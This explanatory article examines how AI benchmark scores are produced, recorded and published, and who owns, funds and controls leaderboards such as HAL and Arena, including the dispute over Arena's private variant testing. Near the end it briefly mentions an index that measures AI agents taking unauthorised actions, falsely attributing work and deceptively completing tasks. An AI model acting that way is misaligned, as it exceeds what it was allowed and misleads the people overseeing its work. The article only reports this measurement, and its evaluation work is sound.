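# Provenance and accreditation of AI leaderboards and evaluation suites

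## How AI evaluation results are produced and published

Developers, governments and buyers compare AI models largely by published test scores. Each score comes from an evaluation suite, or benchmark, which is a set of test tasks and the rules for scoring them. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) traces the word "benchmark" to land surveying, where it meant a groove in a surface that served as a reference point for measuring heights. Most readers see AI scores on a leaderboard, a public table that ranks models by their results. To check a score, they need its provenance, a documented record of who produced it, when, with which model, tasks and software, and what anyone changed afterwards.

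Other fields have older systems for handling the same difficulty. Accreditation is an authorised body's formal recognition that an organisation is competent and impartial for a named scope of work. Measurement traceability relates a result to a stated reference through an unbroken, documented chain of calibrations. How useful either can be for AI evaluation depends on how an AI score is produced and how many organisations help produce it.

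### One score, from task to table

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) publishes results for AI agents, which are models that use tools and act over many steps. One row gives the result of Claude Opus 4.1, an Anthropic model, on TAU-bench Airline, a test in which the agent changes flight reservations for a simulated customer. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (Liu, 2026) recomputed parts of HAL's results from its public archives, so the steps that produced this row are unusually well documented.

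An evaluation result starts with the task authors. Shunyu Yao and three colleagues created the benchmark, which has fifty airline tasks, each with a reference solution, and Sierra Research publishes the code. HAL installs its agents from a modified copy in which three of the fifty reference solutions differ, so any reference to the test needs to specify the version. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) lists the decisions made by whoever designs and maintains a suite: which capabilities it measures, how much each counts, how hard the tasks are and when the suite retires. For SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, 93 developers checked the tasks, with three reviewers for each one, but Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* puts the remaining error rate at 5 to 10%.

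Next, HAL's harness runs the model. A harness is the software that presents tasks to a model, runs its actions and collects its answers. An agent also needs a scaffold, the program that supplies its instructions and tools. Whoever runs the test chooses the harness, scaffold, prompt wording and model settings. How much these choices affect scores depends on the test. Epoch AI, a research group that runs and collects benchmarks, compared four public implementations of GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice questions, and found different prompts or default settings. When it varied these for one open model, average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, a spread that can't be distinguished from chance with so few questions. On SWE-bench Verified, changing only the scaffold made a difference of up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking, according to Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard*.

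The computing resources available to an agent also affect its score. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes an experiment on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work, that varied only the memory and processing power available to each task and kept the model, harness and tasks the same. The success rate was 6 percentage points higher under the most generous of six configurations than under the strictest. Part of the rise came from fewer crashes. The rest came from agents using resource-intensive methods that stricter limits had ruled out, so generous limits in effect changed the test. In a similar experiment on SWE-bench, five times the baseline memory raised the success rate by only about 1.5 points.

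The harness reaches the model through a model provider, the company that serves the model over the internet and is often not its developer. Epoch AI ran several open models on GPQA Diamond through different providers, and each model's score varied by provider. Some providers cut answers short or returned nothing. For one open model, an intermediary failed to pass the setting for how long the model should reason to the provider Amazon Bedrock, and the model scored the same at all three levels of that setting. Epoch AI counted failed requests as wrong answers in this experiment, which exaggerates the provider's effect on scores compared with its normal practice of clearing errors before reporting a score.

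A grader, which can be code, another model or a person, then turns each run into a score. TAU-bench's grader compares the reservation database after the agent's run with the one the reference solution produces. Grading failures can go unnoticed. Liu found that many runs in HAL's airline records counted as failures even though they never reached the grader. Graders can also mark answers wrong for reasons that have little to do with ability. Yi-34B-Chat averaged 15% in Epoch AI's runs of GPQA Diamond, where guessing scores 25%, because it often did not put its answer in the required form.

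The operator, the organisation that runs the leaderboard, publishes the result and can later annotate, replace or withdraw it. HAL's team removed the results of one scaffold after finding benchmark tasks among the examples that the scaffold gave its agents. The Open LLM Leaderboard, which ran on a public copy of a harness from the research group EleutherAI, was stricter about changes. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reports that once someone had submitted a model, the leaderboard made its result public and unchangeable to discourage selective reporting. The leaderboard had stopped taking submissions by March 2025.

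Other people copy published scores, and some alter them. Epoch AI shows results from outside leaderboards next to its own and names the source of each, but says it has less insight into how the outside results were produced. It also combines many benchmarks into an index, for which it resets the scale so that random guessing counts as zero, corrects for known faults in the tasks, and takes each model's highest score across settings. In the first version of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, 43% of the problems in the first three tiers had errors. A raw score of 40% there becomes about 70% when the best achievable score is counted as 100%. The adjustment is reasonable and documented, but someone who quotes the result as "the FrontierMath score" is reporting an adjusted figure, not the one the grader produced.

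Copying also reveals disagreements. Anthropic reported 65% on GPQA Diamond for a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October 2024, while Epoch AI got 55% (±3 points) over 16 runs. Epoch AI suspected that the settings differed but could not confirm this, since evaluators often don't report the prompt and temperature (the setting for randomness in a model's answers). Its later work found developers' figures on this test in line with independent runs, so the gap may have been an exception. *Every Eval Ever* (2026) describes a shared repository built for such cases. It collects records from evaluation software and leaderboards, and when two results for the same model conflict, it keeps both and leaves the discrepancy visible.

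### The roles behind a score

Six roles recur along this chain, and each brings its own power over the number.

| Role | What the holder does | What the holder can change |
|---|---|---|
| Task author | Writes the tasks and scoring rules | What the test measures and how hard it is |
| Operator | Runs the evaluation or leaderboard | Harness, settings, which results appear |
| Custodian | Keeps test questions, run records and published scores intact | Who sees the questions, whether old records survive |
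| Host | Supplies the website or storage | Whether outsiders can reach the table and files |
| Funder | Pays for staff, computing or model access | Which tests happen and how often they repeat |
| Model provider | Serves the model to the harness | Which version answers, with what limits and errors |

For the airline score, Yao and colleagues are the task authors, and HAL's team is both the operator and the custodian of the run archives. Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and data, stores the archives. Funding can influence an evaluation in ordinary ways, such as by limiting the number of runs. In its comparison of providers, Epoch AI averaged four runs per setting instead of the usual 8 to 32 because more would have cost too much. OpenRouter, a service that resells access to models, paid for the credits used on its own platform. Epoch AI disclosed this and said that it kept full editorial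 control.

One organisation can hold nearly all the roles in an evaluation. A developer testing its own model for dangerous capabilities may write the tasks, run them, grade them, keep the records and pay for the work. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, published with the model in 2025, lists both an internal suite of AI research tasks and selected parts of public benchmarks.

Dividing the roles can also leave one party with little control. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) separates authority over an evaluation's design from authority over its infrastructure (computing, data, funding and access to models). In a 2025 joint exercise of national AI safety institutes, Kenyan researchers wrote tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation and translated test data into Kiswahili. Singapore and the United Kingdom led the testing, and the published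 documents record no model run by Kenya. Across twelve African evaluation projects, the paper found that authority over design without authority over infrastructure never gave more than partial independence. The sample is small and was coded from documents, but the finding has a clear explanation, since a team that cannot run a test cannot repeat it to check someone else's result.

### What a 2024 survey of leaderboards found

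Zhao, Bangash and colleagues (2024) published the broadest study of how leaderboard operators work, *On the Workflows and Smells of Leaderboard Operations (LBOps)*. They collected 1,045 leaderboards for large AI models, read their documentation and wrote to many of the operators. They sorted the leaderboards into five workflows, which differ mainly in what outsiders submit and who does the testing.

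| Workflow | What enters the process | Who runs the model | Who scores it | Share of leaderboards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| External evaluation integration | Finished scores | Contributor, or the source of a published figure | The same party | 61.6% |
| Pointwise model evaluation | A model | Operator or independent judges | Operator or judges, usually against reference answers | 41.2% |
| Model output evaluation | The model's answers | Contributor | Operator or judges | 9.1% |
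| Pairwise model evaluation | A model | Operator or judges | Operator or judges, who compare two answers | 2.6% |
| Direct model evaluation | A model | Nobody runs it automatically | Operator or judges, by preference or set criteria | 0.4% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because 150 leaderboards used several workflows. Of the 644 leaderboards in the top line, which accepted finished scores, 564 belonged to a single site, Papers With Code, where registered users could add, edit or remove results themselves. Outside that site, only 80 of 479 leaderboards accepted finished scores, and about nine in ten ran models centrally. The workflow matters more to a reader than a leaderboard's layout, because an operator that accepts finished scores can vouch for little beyond having copied them correctly, unless it also asks for the underlying answers, as the MathVista leaderboard did.

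Zhao and colleagues also catalogued eight recurring defects, which they called "smells", a programmers' term for signs of trouble in code. Entries could be confusing, outdated, inaccessible, wrongly displayed, mismatched with the facts, missing, duplicated or unresponsive. Some cases bear directly on provenance. One leaderboard's scores came from prompts with ten worked examples, although readers would have understood that the prompts had none. The C-Eval leaderboard showed different results on GitHub and on its own website. Of the 1,045 leaderboards, some 195 gave no link to a publication, codebase or website for the models they ranked, and only 367 had a linked code repository.

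The researchers confirmed 476 cases, and they or the operators fixed 207 of them. No operator refuted a case. The researchers chose which reports to file, and many went unanswered, so the catalogue is better evidence of what goes wrong than of how often. It is also skewed towards faults that visitors can see. The HAL errors that Liu found in 2026 were in the code behind the table, and came to light only when someone recomputed the scores from the run records.

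### How scores enter safety decisions

Several AI developers have written safety frameworks, which are company policies that tie the precautions a model needs to what it can do. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and eleven other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. A capability threshold in such a framework is the point at which a model needs stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* sets two thresholds, High for capabilities that could amplify existing routes to severe harm and Critical for capabilities that could open new ones. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not deploy a model at the High threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the risks, and the same duty applies during development for a model at the Critical threshold.

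A developer's evaluation results can lead it to restrict its own work on a model. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that, based on internal evaluations and expert assessments, the company could not rule out Critical cybersecurity capability in an upcoming model, Astra. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that work involving Astra now required the strictest security, that many Astra workloads were on hold until they met that standard, and that the company monitored all use of the model with tools. OpenAI both ran the internal evaluations and decided how to respond to the results.

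Eriksson and colleagues note that regulators also use benchmarks to help decide which general-purpose models count as posing systemic risk under the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI. Benchmarks influence procurement less directly. Software teams use leaderboards to choose among outside suppliers' models, and Anthropic observes that scores increasingly inform decisions about which models to deploy, even when the leading models are only a few points apart. It advises scepticism about leads of less than 3 points unless the test configurations are documented and match.

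### An example: 92 of 200

In a hypothetical case, a developer tests a model on 200 tasks that measure a dangerous capability, and must add safeguards if the model solves 100 of them (50%). The model solves 92 (46%), eight short of the threshold.

Real thresholds are seldom this precise. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes its thresholds in words and acknowledges that the company cannot yet give much advance detail on which evaluations will show that a model has passed one. A fixed numerical threshold lets us measure the size of an error in tasks. A shift of 6 points, as in Anthropic's experiment with computing resources, would equal 12 tasks. Faults in 5 to 10% of the tasks, the estimate for SWE-bench Verified, would affect 10 to 20. Both figures come from other tests and give only a rough sense of scale, but both are larger than the gap of eight tasks.

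Someone who has to act on the 46% can ask three questions. The first is whether the test is valid, meaning whether these 200 tasks track the danger. The second is whether the developer ran it correctly, for instance whether every attempt reached the grader and whether the provider served the full model. The third is whether an outsider can check who is responsible for the result, including who wrote the tasks, who paid and who could have changed the result since. A good answer to one does not settle the others. A developer may run a poor test flawlessly, or run a good one correctly but keep all the records to itself. Validity has a large literature, and Eriksson and colleagues reviewed about 100 studies from it. The subject here is how to run tests correctly and how to check who is responsible for the results.

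## Finding out who owns, funds and controls a leaderboard

An outsider trying to find out who is responsible for a published score usually has to start with the leaderboard's operator, which decides what results the public sees. A familiar name can mislead people about who the operator is. Arena, a leaderboard that ranks AI models by users' votes, began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, but now belongs to a company that sells evaluations to the developers whose models it ranks.

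### Seven facts to look for

| What to find | Where to look | If the fact is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Legal owner | Terms of service, privacy notice, company or charity register | Nobody identifiable has to answer for an error |
| Investors | Announcements by the company, its lawyers and its investors; investors' portfolio pages | A ranked developer, or someone with a stake in one, may own part of the operator |
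| Paying customers | Product pages, interviews with executives, a charity's accounts | Ranked developers may be paying |
| Who chooses the tests | Methodology page, research paper, version history | Compare the ranking with one from a different suite before relying on it |
| Who supplies computing power and model access | Acknowledgements, methodology page, terms of providers' credit schemes | Don't assume that the operator could repeat the test |
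| Who can add, hide or delete results | Listing and removal policies, changelog, history of the data files | A score may be the best of several, and a model's absence means little |
| Who can withdraw the resources | Grant terms, model providers' terms, hosting agreement | Save a copy and don't count on a later repeat |

Investors are often the easiest entry to fill in, because the parties to a funding round tend to announce it. The last two rows take more work. Operators rarely announce deletions, but many keep their tables in files with a full change history. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) used the change history of Arena's files on Hugging Face to track its ratings and vote counts from January 2024 to April 2025.

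Each entry needs a date, since a company can take on new owners within months. When a fact can't be found, the entry should be "unknown", with the date on which someone asked the operator. An unknown doesn't prove a conflict of interest, and how much it matters depends on the decision. For example, the hypothetical developer whose model solved 92 of 200 dangerous tasks, eight short of the threshold for extra safeguards, gains from a low score, whereas on most leaderboards a developer wants a high one. If it can discard runs without telling anyone, its score of 46% may be the lowest of several results.

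### Who designs a test and who can run it

The owner of a leaderboard does not always control the evaluation. Adan and colleagues developed a framework for examining control of an evaluation, called PAAI (Power, Access, Adequacy and Independence). Power concerns who decides what to test and who controls the resources. Access covers the terms on which an evaluator gets those resources and for how long. Adequacy concerns whether the evaluation is rigorous and suits the setting where people will use the model. An evaluator is independent if it can choose its targets, run and repeat its tests, and publish without needing a provider's goodwill.

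Power has two parts, design authority and infrastructure authority. Design authority includes setting the rules, such as what counts as harm and how the grader works, and the lesser power to contribute tasks or data under somebody else's rules. An evaluator is coded as having infrastructure authority if no provider can take the resources back at will during the funded period. A foundation's grant therefore counts as the evaluator's own resources, while credits from a model provider give only partial control.

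Crossing the two parts gives four configurations.

| Configuration | Who designs the evaluation | Who controls the infrastructure | Where it appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extractive collaboration | Outsiders, or the evaluator in part | Outsiders | 4 of 12 African projects |
| Dependent innovation | The evaluator | Outsiders, or the project ran no models | 5 of 12 |
| Constrained independence | The evaluator | The evaluator, fully or in part | 3 of 12 |
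| Execution without design | Others | The evaluator runs the tests | Joint exercises only |

In one extractive case, hospitals in five African countries supplied fetal ultrasound scans for a study led from Barcelona. The African sites had no part in design or analysis, and a lack of expensive hardware can't explain this, because the study ran on a single consumer graphics card. Only two projects reached high independence: a speech-recognition study by Sunbird AI in Uganda, which had a foundation grant, and SAfriSenti, a South African university project on sentiment analysis.

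The second and third configurations differ only slightly. Lelapa AI in South Africa ran its benchmark on free Microsoft credits and counts as having partial infrastructure authority. AfroBench and IrokoBench also relied on providers' credits but count as having none. All three received the same independence rating, "partial", so the terms of the credits matter more than the configuration label.

To test whether a shortage of money in Africa explained these results, the researchers coded the roles of all ten members of an international network of AI safety institutes in three joint exercises from 2024 and 2025. In every exercise, the lead institutes also ran the models and built the analysis tools. Australia ran its own tests in both of the later exercises. Canada translated and annotated data and wrote the analyses for Cantonese and Farsi but, like Kenya, has no documented model run in any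 exercise, so national income can't be the whole explanation. The documents can't show whether Canada or Kenya chose its role.

The division of roles may have made the grading less reliable. In the exercise on AI agents, automated graders were least reliable for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kenya, which could have spotted errors in Kiswahili, had no control over the graders. However, nothing in the records shows that a different division of authority would have produced better graders.

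There are two reasons to be cautious about PAAI as evidence. It defines independence partly as the ability to run and repeat tests, so some link between infrastructure and independence follows from the definition, as the researchers acknowledge. Also, two of the paper's seven authors work at the University of the Witwatersrand, one of the two universities behind SAfriSenti. The framework is still useful as a checklist because it draws attention to the bottom rows of the control map, which a search for owners and investors would miss.

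### How Arena became a company

On Arena, a user types a prompt, receives answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. Operators and researchers call each comparison a battle. The site was previously called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, which makes its records harder to search for. The research project started in 2023 and the company in 2025, so sources give different founding dates. SiliconANGLE (2026) gives the first, and *Arena*, a page by the investor Lightspeed, gives the second. Lightspeed lists co-founders Anastasios Angelopoulos as chief executive, Wei-Lin Chiang as chief technology officer and Ion Stoica as chairman.

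The company has announced $450 million of investment in three rounds, including $100 million in May 2025 and $150 million in January 2026. Cooley's *LMArena Secures $150 Million Series A* (2026), an announcement by the company's law firm, put its value after the January round at $1.7 billion and named the lead investors as Felicis and UC Investments. UC Investments manages the University of California's assets, so the university where Arena began also has a financial interest in it. Andreessen Horowitz, Kleiner Perkins, Lightspeed and three smaller funds also invested in that round.

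In October 2026 Arena raised $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion, figures that also appear in Forbes Greece's *Arena* (2026). *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026) names Lightspeed and Khosla Ventures as the leads and lists Salesforce Ventures and Dell Technologies Capital among the new investors. Both new investors belong to companies that sell AI products or the hardware for them. Venture firms often hold stakes in many AI companies, so the next step in finding out who controls Arena would be to check whether its investors also own shares in developers it ranks.

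Arena's customers are easier to identify as a group than by name. Its paid service, AI Evaluations, began in September 2025 and gives AI developers and other companies detailed analyses based on Arena users' activity. Constantin (2026) reported in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* that the service had reached $100 million in annualised revenue by June 2026, more than three times the December figure. Annualised revenue projects recent income over a full year, and Arena's chief executive acknowledged that customers pay by use and have not committed to recurring payments. Sacra, an investment research firm, notes that Arena's growth therefore depends on how actively developers test and release models.

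Arena therefore earns money from companies that care about how they rank on its leaderboard. That is a conflict of interest, though it doesn't show that any customer has bought a better rank. It would help to know how much each ranked developer pays and whether the staff who sell evaluations are separate from those who set the ranking rules.

In PAAI's terms, Arena sets the rules, and its users supply the content by writing prompts and casting votes. Developers of closed models hold part of the infrastructure authority, because they can switch off access to their models.

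### What "The Leaderboard Illusion" found

Singh and colleagues published the most detailed outside study of Arena in April 2025, shortly before Arena's first investment round. They combined records of about 2 million battles with leaderboard files covering 243 models from 42 developers. They also collected 5,800 battles from the site between January and March 2025 to find models that were being tested but were not yet public. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, an AI company whose models compete on Arena. They disclosed this and said the study grew out of a complaint that Arena was showing one of Cohere's models too rarely.

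Arena's scores come from the Bradley-Terry model, a standard method for ranking players from pairwise contests. Each model *i* has a strength π<sub>i</sub>, and the probability that it beats model *j* is π<sub>i</sub> / (π<sub>i</sub> + π<sub>j</sub>). The published scores put these strengths on a scale like chess ratings, where a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of votes. The method can rank two models that were never compared directly if they share opponents, but it assumes that the contests are an unbiased sample of each model's performance.

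**Private testing and selective publication.** Arena let developers test several unreleased model variants under code names and didn't require them to publish the results. In the run-up to Llama 4's release, Meta had 27 private variants on the main leaderboard and 16 more on the one for images. Google had 10. The researchers found none from academic laboratories.

A developer that tests *N* variants and publishes only the best score gains an advantage even if the variants are equally good, because each score includes some luck and the highest of several tends to be a lucky one. In symbols, E[max(β̂<sub>1</sub>, …, β̂<sub>N</sub>)] > E[β̂<sub>k</sub>] whenever *N* is at least 2 and the scores vary by chance. The leaderboard then lists an extreme value, which breaks the assumption of unbiased sampling.

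The researchers also tried this on the live site by submitting two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a Cohere model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with margins of error of about 20 points each, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

**Unequal access to data.** A developer that serves its own model to Arena sees every prompt users send it, while a developer whose model runs on someone else's servers could request only 20% of its model's data. Some models also appeared more often than others. On their busiest days, single models from Google and OpenAI took part in up to 34% of battles, compared with 3.3% for the small company Reka. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone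 can download, together received 29.7%.

"The Leaderboard Illusion" tested whether training on Arena data helps, using three versions of a small Cohere model that differed only in their share of that data. Another model judged each version's answers against those of Llama-3.1-8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts taken from Arena. The win rate was 23.5% with no Arena data, 42.7% with a 30% share and 49.9% with 70%. On MMLU, a general knowledge test, the three versions scored 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%, so the improvement was largely confined to prompts like Arena's.

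**Silent removal.** Arena's public code listed 47 models as retired. Singh and colleagues counted 205 that had almost stopped appearing in battles, with no notice to their developers. The two counts must overlap, because they add up to more than the 243 models in the study. The researchers found that 87.8% of open-weight models had become inactive or been retired, compared with 80% of proprietary ones. A retired model can stay in the table, but its score reflects the prompts used while it was active. The share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025, so a model retired before then that was strong in Russian would not benefit from the increase.

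### Arena's reply

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputed much of this. It said that any developer could test as many variants as capacity allowed, and that Cohere itself had tested nine unreleased models in early 2025, two to three times as many as OpenAI or xAI. It also denied that private testing was an unstated policy. LMSYS (2024), the research group that ran Arena at the time, had published rules for anonymous testing. But LMArena promised to "explicitly state" that developers could test multiple variants, which implies that the existing policy had not made this clear.

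The two sides disagreed most sharply over how much selection raises a score. Singh and colleagues had illustrated the effect with simulations, reporting a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in their summary of findings but about 50 points from 20 in their main text. LMArena replied that the gain depended on how widely the simulated scores were spread, which the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. The two results support this objection because they imply different spreads. For normally distributed scores, the best of 10 is on average 1.5 standard deviations above the mean and the best of 20 about 1.9, so the first result implies a standard deviation of about 65 points and the second one of about 27.

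LMArena estimated that 50 private tests with 3,000 votes would produce a gain of 11 points, which would shrink to zero as new votes arrived. It also pointed out that the margins of error for Cohere's two identical copies overlapped, so their scores did not really differ. This is correct, but it doesn't answer the criticism, because a developer that can hide the lower score benefits from this noise. If margins of 20 points are 95% intervals, the standard deviation is about 10, and the best of 27 identical copies would score on average about 20 points too high. That is less than the simulations suggest, but more than enough to pass several competitors.

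Fresh votes reduce the advantage, but only gradually. LMArena had been announcing the scores of privately tested models once they had 2,000 votes, counted from the start of testing, so the score announced at launch could include the full bias.

A developer can also gain because its variants really differ. LMArena considers this legitimate because, it says, a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. That argument holds only if the public gets the model that users voted on, which didn't happen with Llama 4. In a statement reproduced by the software developer Willison (2025), LMArena said that Meta should have made clearer that its entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena then added the publicly available version to the leaderboard, released more than 2,000 battle results and changed its rules.

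Some other disagreements are smaller than they look. LMArena said the paper put open models' share of the leaderboard at only 8.8%, and that the true share was 40.9%. Singh and colleagues give 8.9% for fully open-source models and count open-weight models separately. Together the two figures come to 38.6%, close to LMArena's 40.9%. On training data, LMArena objected that ArenaHard uses an AI judge and so can't show a gain on Arena itself. The objection is fair, although Singh and colleagues report that ArenaHard's rankings correlate at 98.6% with those from human votes.

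### What Arena changed

The paper ended with five recommendations. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, its current policy, adopts one of them fully.

| Recommendation in 2025 | Arena's current policy |
|---|---|
| Publish every score, including those of private variants | Arena shares private results only with the developer, but nobody can stop a test of a public model once it starts |
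| Cap private variants, for example at three per developer at a time | No fixed number; capacity sets the limit |
| Retire equal shares of proprietary, open-weight and open-source models | No shares; Arena keeps the right to retire models |
| Choose battles so as to reduce uncertainty in the ranking | Public models usually have equal chances, with adjustments for "leaderboard integrity and overall user experience" |
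| List every removed model | A public list |

The list of retired models dates from June 2025, according to LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*. Arena also marks the score of any model it tested anonymously as preliminary until enough new votes arrive after release. In its reply to the paper, it had promised to do this only for developers that tested more than ten variants at once, and only until 2,000 new votes arrived. The rule now covers more models but no longer specifies the number of votes.

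Other rules address the Llama 4 problem. A developer that wants a score on launch day must confirm in writing that the tested model is the one it will release. If Arena finds a difference, it removes the model until it can retest it.

Developers can still test several variants and publish only the one they release. Arena now openly allows this, and up to 80% of battles may include an unreleased model. The company says anyone can audit the leaderboard with its public code and the fraction of data it releases. An auditor could recompute published scores that way but not learn how many variants a developer had tried. The public files can also lag behind the site. In the Hugging Face discussion *Text style control is out of sync*, andreferretti pointed out that a model in the site's top ten was missing from the dataset, and a member of Arena's staff added it by hand.

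The policy also changes. The 30 April 2026 version of Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* allowed a developer to choose the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives) for the test of its public model. It also mentioned extra battles for new and leading models. The current version contains neither statement. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records new models and changes of method, but anyone who needs to know which rules applied to an older score should save a dated copy of the policy.

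### Three other operators

Artificial Analysis, which compares models for buyers, combines nine tests in its Intelligence Index, some built in-house and others taken from outside. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking* publishes the weight of each. FrontierCode 2.0, which counts for 15%, comes from Cognition, a company that sells coding agents. Cognition therefore defines good code for a test in its own market, while Artificial Analysis decides how much that test counts. Anyone tracing who controls the index has to look up the owners and funders of both companies and of every other outside test developer.

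Five of the nine tests, with 60% of the total weight, are private. This protects the questions from leaking into training data but prevents outsiders from repeating the tests. Because the weights are published, a reader who distrusts FrontierCode can remove it and recalculate the index from the scores on the other eight tests.

Scale AI, which supplies data to AI developers, runs the SEAL leaderboards. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) classed Scale's leaderboard as privately curated, in contrast to Arena, where the public supplies the prompts. When only the operator holds the questions, outsiders depend heavily on its independence. Later in 2025, Meta, which develops models that SEAL might rank, invested in Scale, so earlier descriptions of SEAL can't show that it is independent today. To judge that, a reader would need to know the size of Meta's stake, any voting rights or board seats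 that came with it, and whether Meta's staff are allowed to see test questions. OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath raises the same question about access to test questions.

SAfriSenti is an example of a university project with few such ties. Its team controlled the design, data and publication, ran models on its own institutions' hardware with some rented cloud computing, and had no external funding. The project depended on volunteers to label its data, which limited its scale. Like the other African benchmarking projects that Adan and colleagues studied, it documents no computing resources beyond the current project. A university operator with no investors may still be unable to test next year's models.

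### Does control of a benchmark shape the account of AI progress?

*The Benchmark Ceiling* argues that whoever controls a benchmark gains power over how the public, investors and regulators understand AI progress. It supports this with a simple economic model. Each test item *j* has an initial weight ω<sub>j</sub><sup>0</sup>. A company *i* can spend effort ℓ<sub>i</sub> on influencing the design, which changes the weight to

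ω<sub>j</sub> = ω<sub>j</sub><sup>0</sup> + λℓ<sub>i</sub>a<sub>ij</sub>

Here λ measures how open the design process is to influence, and a<sub>ij</sub> shows whether the item suits the company's strengths. The incentive to exert influence grows with λ and with the rewards for a high score. An operator can have this effect without adjusting any numbers, since leaving an item out is the same as giving it a weight of zero.

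Given its assumptions, the model shows that companies have a motive, but not that they act on it or that the public account changes as a result. The paper's own data, on what experts earn for AI training and evaluation work, don't address this either. The Arena study is more relevant because it shows that rules on private testing, sampling and removal can change ranks, and that some developers used private testing much more than others. It is harder to establish whether changed ranks then alter what people believe about AI progress. Singh and colleagues describe Arena as highly influential in the media, industry and research, but they did not measure that influence.

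The Llama 4 case suggests a limit on this power. Anyone could compare the public model with the one on the leaderboard, and Arena had to correct the record. Control of a benchmark probably matters most when outsiders can't make such comparisons because the questions are private or the models are unreleased, and safety evaluations often involve both.

Defenders of commercial operators can reply that somebody has to pay for testing. They can draw on *The Benchmark Ceiling* itself, which argues that good benchmarks benefit many people who never pay for them, so a private producer captures only a fraction α of their value and invests too little. Selling evaluations raises α, which gives the operator more reason to do the difficult work of keeping its tests fresh. In *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma*, the AI researcher Lambert (2026) considers it harder to create meaningful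 tests for the best models than to raise scores on existing ones.

Arena's growth is consistent with this. LMArena (2026) counted more than 400 new model evaluations and 50 million votes between its first two investment rounds, about seven months apart. Singh and colleagues had found 243 public models over the previous 16 months. The two counts aren't directly comparable, because Arena's includes code-named models, but activity clearly increased. The public benefited less than these totals suggest, since Arena released only about 145,000 battle records between the two rounds, roughly three for every thousand votes.

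However, the claim that nobody else would fund such tests is overstated. Arena became the industry's favourite leaderboard before it had a paid product. Sunbird AI used a foundation grant, and SAfriSenti had no external funding. Commercial revenue seems to buy volume and speed that these smaller projects could not match. It is less likely to pay for work that customers do not want to see, such as publishing the scores of variants that did badly.

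*The Benchmark Ceiling* proposes to separate the two problems by keeping live questions secret while opening up the procedures and governance around them, with public funding. No one has yet tested that arrangement at Arena's scale. Commercial operators are also moving into safety. According to Arena's *Product Changelog*, the company launched an Alignment Index in October 2026 that measures unauthorised actions, false attribution and deceptive completion of tasks by AI agents. Anyone planning to cite it in a safety decision should first find out whether developers can privately test unreleased variants on it, as they can on Arena's main leaderboard, and which of the ranked developers are paying customers.

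## Recording how a score was produced

Small differences in how someone runs a test can change the result, so readers can misread a leaderboard's scores even when they know who owns it. In 2023, Hugging Face researchers noticed that LLaMA-65B had two scores on the general knowledge test MMLU, 63.7 and 48.8. According to IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation*, they needed a lengthy investigation to trace the gap to different harnesses. *Rollout Cards* (Masters, Liu and Albrecht, 2026) attributes the gap to the harnesses' prompts and how they extracted answers. Neither score came with the prompts and outputs that an outsider would need to recompute it.

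### What a record needs to contain

The table lists what another person needs in order to repeat or challenge a score. The middle column shows invented entries for the hypothetical 92-of-200 test.

| Field | Entry for the 92-of-200 test | Error that a missing entry can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Model and access route | Internal model, exact saved version, run on the developer's own servers with safeguards off | A different or weakened model answered |
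| Tasks | Suite version and 200 task identifiers | The evaluator used an easier subset |
| Prompts, tools and settings | Saved prompts; command line but no internet; temperature and length limit | Poor instructions held the model back, or it looked up the answers |
| Attempts | One per task | The score counts the best of several attempts |
| Harness and grader | Exact code version of each | A software fault or an unusual scoring rule produced the result |
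| Date | 2–4 June 2026 | The provider changed the model between two tests |
| Who ran it | The developer's evaluation team | Readers take a self-assessment for an independent test |
| Who paid | The developer | The funder benefits from a particular result |
| Exclusions and failures | No tasks excluded; 12 runs crashed before grading and count as failures | Crashes look like a lack of ability |

The last row could change the decision about extra safeguards. Only 188 of the 200 runs reached the grader, a graded fraction of 94%. If the model had solved the other 12 tasks at the same rate as the rest, its total would be about 98, below the threshold of 100. If it had solved all 12, its total would be 104. The developer needs to rerun those tasks before anyone relies on the 46%.

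Evaluators should record the access route as carefully as the model's name, because some providers serve a model at lower numerical precision or with a shorter input limit. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from ten governments' AI institutes, warns that such changes are hard to spot in average scores. It advises evaluators to compare a small trial run with published results and investigate large differences.

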